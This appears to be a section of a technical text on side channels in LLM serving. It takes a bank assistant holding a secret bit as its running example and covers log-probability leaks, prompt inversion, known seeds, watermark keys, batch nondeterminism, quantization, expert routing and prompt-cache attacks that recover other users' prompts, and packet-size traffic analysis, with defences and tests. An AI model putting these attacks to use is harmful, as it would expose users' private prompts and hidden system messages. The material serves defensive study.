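Some model interfaces return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. If the bank passes these on, the customer sees the distribution as well as one draw from it. In the "Certainly" channel, that opening has a log-probability of −0.92 when *h* = 0 and −0.36 when *h* = 1, so a single query reveals *h*. With text alone, the customer needs about fifty replies to reduce the error to 1.4%.

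The advantage is larger for small leaks, as it was for the auditor who could read the model's scores. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51, a customer would need roughly 27,000 sampled replies to guess *h* correctly 95% of the time. One query can replace those replies unless numerical noise is unusually large.

A limit on ε or on the total variation distance between sampled replies therefore does not cover an interface that also returns log-probabilities. The guarantees of DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk likewise cover only the sampled tokens, not the probabilities used to sample them. The blind assistant is still safe, because its log-probabilities depend only on a conversation that is the same for both values of *h*.

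An attacker doesn't have to know in advance which token to watch. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes models trained to reconstruct a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from several steps of a reply. A model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so an attacker can compress each distribution without losing information. The method also recovered hidden system messages, where a developer might put *h*.

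The bank should remove log-probabilities from everything a customer can receive, including error reports. Rounding them is not enough, because *h* can move a value across a rounding boundary. Even after they are removed, an attacker can estimate the probabilities from many sampled replies, as *Language Model Inversion* points out, so the bank still has to count repeated queries. Its auditors need the exact numbers and can get them through an internal interface.

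### What a known seed reveals

An observer who knows the seed of the pseudorandom generator knows the random tape, and for that observer the assistant is a deterministic program.

Suppose the sampler opens with "Certainly" whenever its next random number is below the probability of that opening. If the customer knows that the number is 0.55, the opening reveals *h*, because 0.55 lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The random number falls in that range 30% of the time. The chance that it never does so in ten replies is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. In that case the customer has to guess, so the overall error rate is 1.4%. Without the seed, the customer needs fifty replies to reach the same error rate.

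The program that hides *h* behind a fair coin does worse. It leaks nothing while the result of the flip is secret, but it leaks the whole bit once the customer knows the result.

A known seed doesn't harm a blind assistant that uses the same random numbers for both values of *h*. In the earlier fraud-check example, however, an observer who knows the seed no longer has to search all possible seeds. They only have to compute two replies, one for each starting point, and see which one arrived.

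Users can sometimes choose or guess the seed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's interface had a seed field in 2024, and if the bank forwards such a field, customers can set the seed. If a program takes its seed from the clock in milliseconds, someone who knows the time to within a second has only 1,000 candidates to try.

The remedy is to draw a new seed for each request from a cryptographically strong source, keep it secret, and use separate streams for secret and public calls. The server also has to keep each stream attached to its request. *CoRun* (2026), a design for repeatable inference, ties the generator's state to the request rather than to its slot in the server's queue, so a request gets the same random number even if it moves to another slot.

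### Keyed sampling and undetectable watermarks

An undetectable watermark is a signal in a reply that only the holder of a key can detect. The sampler replaces its random numbers with the output of a keyed pseudorandom function, which computes each number from the key and earlier text. People without the key can't distinguish these numbers from random ones, so the replies look ordinary to them. The key holder can recompute the numbers and check whether the text fits them.

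Suppose a reply has 20 places where the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, and the sampler picks the first token when its number is below 0.5. A marked reply matches the recomputed numbers in all 20 places, which an unmarked reply does by chance about once in a million times. A careful scheme also needs some fresh randomness at the start, because otherwise the same message would always produce the same reply, and that repetition would reveal that something was unusual.

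This is computational noninterference with an exception for the key holder, who is in the same position as someone who knows the seed. If the assistant has *h* in its prompt, the key holder can therefore infer *h* from fewer replies than a customer needs. The guarantee should name the key holder as a separate observer. The bank should make sure neither the key nor the decision to mark a reply depends on *h*. Tests run without the key can miss such a dependence, so the bank also has to control the sampler's code.

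### Why replies vary at temperature zero

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of sampling, which a fixed seed removes, from numerical differences, which can remain. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server usually processes several requests together in a batch. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split a long sum differently for different batch sizes. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason hosted models are not deterministic at *T* = 0. The usual kernels give identical results when rerun on an identical batch, which counts against the earlier common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. But the batch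 size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control.

The lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at *T* = 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change greedy replies. In reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

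Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this variation as a temperature. A service's background temperature is the setting at which a stable reference model would vary as much as the service does at *T* = 0, averaged over the conditions in which the service runs. They estimated it as follows:

1. They asked a local reference model 200 questions, 32 times each, at a range of temperatures.
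2. For each question and temperature, they recorded the largest share of identical answers.
3. They asked the hosted model the same questions 100 times each at *T* = 0 and recorded the same figure.
4. They chose the temperature at which the two sets of figures were most alike.

For GPT-4.1-nano, one reference model gave 0.05 and another 0.10, averaging 0.075. Smaller tests with 30 questions gave 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave identical answers each time it was asked the same question. The disagreement between the reference models shows that the method is still rough. A low value also does not establish security, because it measures how much replies vary, not whether the variation depends on *h*.

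Numerical noise mainly puts a reply at risk when two tokens are almost tied. At *T* = 0.05, a token whose score is 0.1 below the leader's has a 12% chance of being chosen over it, while one whose score is 1 below has a chance of about two in a billion.

### When other traffic becomes an input

Batch-dependent arithmetic leaks *h* only if *h* affects the batch. If the bank runs its own server and requests the staff note and the customer's reply at the same time, the batch contains one more request when *h* = 1. The extra request can change the rounding, and so change which of two nearly tied tokens appears in the customer's reply. Garby and colleagues' assumption that a reply's distribution depends only on its conversation is then false, even though the prompt contains no trace of *h*.

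This channel is narrow. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the numerical differences come from the order in which a token's own sums are done, not from the values of other tokens in the batch. Other requests affect the result through features such as their number and length. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far token probabilities spread at different batch sizes on four GPU models. Someone who could read such probabilities might be able to estimate the server's load, but none of these experiments recovered a secret this way.

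Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence by adding each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman prompt. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the one in SGLang.

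The bank should test such a mode with its own model before relying on it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same text always led to bit-for-bit identical scores. They varied the other requests in the batch, how the server split a long prompt into chunks, whether it computed a position while reading a prompt or writing a reply, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request.

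| Model and serving mode | Batch | Chunks | Reading or writing | Stored work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
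| Gemma3-4B, SGLang deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The entries are matching pairs, and all the vLLM and SGLang rows use the same attention code, FlashAttention 3. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM passed every test with Llama but failed in all four categories with Gemma. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug for the mode's intended use.

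Their own server, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that it is deterministic. They call a server deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always get identical scores and tokens at every position that both runs reach. This is deterministic noninterference, where the secret is the other users' requests and the stored work. It is progress-insensitive because other traffic may still delay a reply or stop it partway. The proof assumes that some parts are correct, including the compiler that produces the kernels. In one test, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes.

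Other approaches have less overhead. *CoRun* keeps faster kernels and pads the work to a fixed shape, so the arithmetic doesn't change when other requests arrive or finish. *LLM-42* argues for enforcing determinism only on requests that need it, such as safety audits. If the bank does that, *h* must not influence which requests it selects. Otherwise a customer could ask the same question repeatedly at *T* = 0 and infer *h* from whether the replies vary.

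### When the contents of other requests get through

Some methods for saving memory and computing time create a wider channel between requests, because one request's result depends on the values in another. Batch-invariant summation does not help, because the calculation itself mixes the requests.

Dynamic quantization, for example, can make a customer's scores depend on other requests in the same batch. To save memory, the server rounds the network's intermediate values to a small set of levels, such as 256, spaced between the smallest and largest values it finds. In the per-tensor version, it takes these two values from the whole batch. Suppose the customer's values lie between −1 and 1. The levels are then about 0.008 apart, and the server stores 0.5 as 0.502. If another request in the batch contains the value 9, the levels are about 0.039 apart, and the server stores 0.5 as 0.510.

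*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to recover another user's text. The attacker shares a batch with the victim and reads the log-probability of the top token in the attacker's own reply. The attacker then runs the same model with one candidate after another in the victim's place until the log-probability matches. In the completed runs, the attack recovered 99.6–100% of tokens in secret texts of up to 20 tokens. It took an average of 985 and 1,343 guesses per token on the two general-purpose models, compared with about 25,000 for a random search.

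The conditions favoured the attacker. The models had only 1 million to 135 million parameters, and each batch held only the attacker and the victim. Foerster and colleagues excluded runs that took longer than four hours. With the smallest model, only 12 of 100 runs on Wikipedia text and 8 of 100 on news text finished in time. The researchers did not attack a commercial service. When they sent one prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model at *T* = 0, the log-probabilities varied enough that noise might hide the signal.

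The server can fix this by choosing the levels separately for each token, so that other requests have no effect on them. Most serving programs already do this for 8-bit integers, but Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's built-in mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers used per-tensor levels by default.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, can have a similar problem. In some designs, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so tokens from different users compete for places. Foerster and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on such designs. In one, an attacker steals another user's prompt by exploiting the rule for breaking ties between tokens. In the other, an attacker violates integrity by filling the experts' buffers to change or degrade someone else's replies. The bank can avoid both attacks by using a model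 that routes each token independently of other requests, or by never batching requests with different labels together.

Servers also cache their work on a prompt so that they can process later prompts with the same beginning faster. If users share this cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure how soon the reply starts. Foerster and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed earlier users' prompts this way from the caches of SGLang and vLLM. At the bank, a fast reply to a prompt that begins with its internal instructions for investigations would show that someone had recently used them. Separate caches for each customer and each label prevent this leak. Computing identical scores with and without the cache, as Vosti does, does not prevent it, because response times still differ.

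### Time and packet sizes

If noninterference for *h* covers the text of a reply, it also covers the length, because the length can be calculated from the text and equal distributions of text give equal distributions of length. It doesn't cover how long the reply takes to arrive. The staff-note program makes an extra model call when *h* = 1, so the customer may notice a longer wait.

People who watch the network are separate observers. They can't read the encrypted reply, but they can tell the size of each message because encryption adds a nearly constant amount to it. When a service sends a reply token by token, an eavesdropper sees a sequence of sizes and delays. The secret here is the customer's question, which the model has to read.

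McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much this sequence reveals about the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each 100 times to 28 commercial models at *T* = 1. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Small changes in spacing made every prompt unique, which kept caches from affecting the results. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

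They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71.2% for the model that leaked least. In the text, they report scores above 98% for the 17 models, but their detailed results show only 12 above that level. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

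McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 were a target. They acknowledge that these figures are extrapolations, and the experiment is too small to establish them. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, the earlier 3/*n* rule would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 0.026%, or 2.6 in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found 20% of the targets would have about 13 false alarms for every correct detection.

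Changing the temperature is not a defence. In tests on GPT-4o between *T* = 0 and *T* = 1, the attack had no statistically significant trend. They also measured three direct defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

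These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the measurements, but some other providers declined.

McDonald and Bar Or also summarize earlier attacks that use related signals. One reconstructs replies from the lengths of individual tokens. Another exploits speculative decoding, which produces easy text faster than difficult text. A third estimates the number of tokens from the total response time, which can reveal, for example, the language of a translation.

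If the bank doesn't need to stream replies, it can close most of these channels by sending every reply as one message of fixed size, exactly 20 seconds after the customer's question. If a reply isn't ready by then or is too long, the bank sends a standard apology of the same size instead. If the text has the same distribution for both values of *h*, only the frequency of apologies can depend on *h*. By the earlier bound for compatible subdistributions, if at most 1% of replies are replaced by the apology for either value, the total variation distance is at most 0.01.

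### Tests for the deployed system

The evidence ranges from attacks on commercial services to effects that could leak a secret but have not been shown to do so. The bank can test its own service for each.

| Possible leak | Evidence so far | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Demonstrated: recovery of hidden prompts | Inspect every field that a customer can receive, including in error messages |
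| Known seeds or keys | Follows directly from how sampling works | Send the same message twice at *T* = 1 and look for identical long replies; list everyone who has access to seeds and keys |
| Batch size | Demonstrated changes in replies, but no recovered secret | Repeat a message at *T* = 0 when the server is idle and when it is busy |
| Shared quantization levels | Demonstrated on small models in a laboratory | Keep one request fixed, change only the text of the other requests in its batch, and compare the scores bit for bit |
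| Expert routing | Published attacks on particular designs | Run the same comparison with requests that compete for the same experts |
| Shared prompt caches | Published attacks on SGLang and vLLM | Send a prompt from one account, then time the same prompt from another |
| Packet sizes and timing | Demonstrated on commercial models, before several providers introduced fixes | Record encrypted traffic for both values of *h* and train a classifier to tell them apart |
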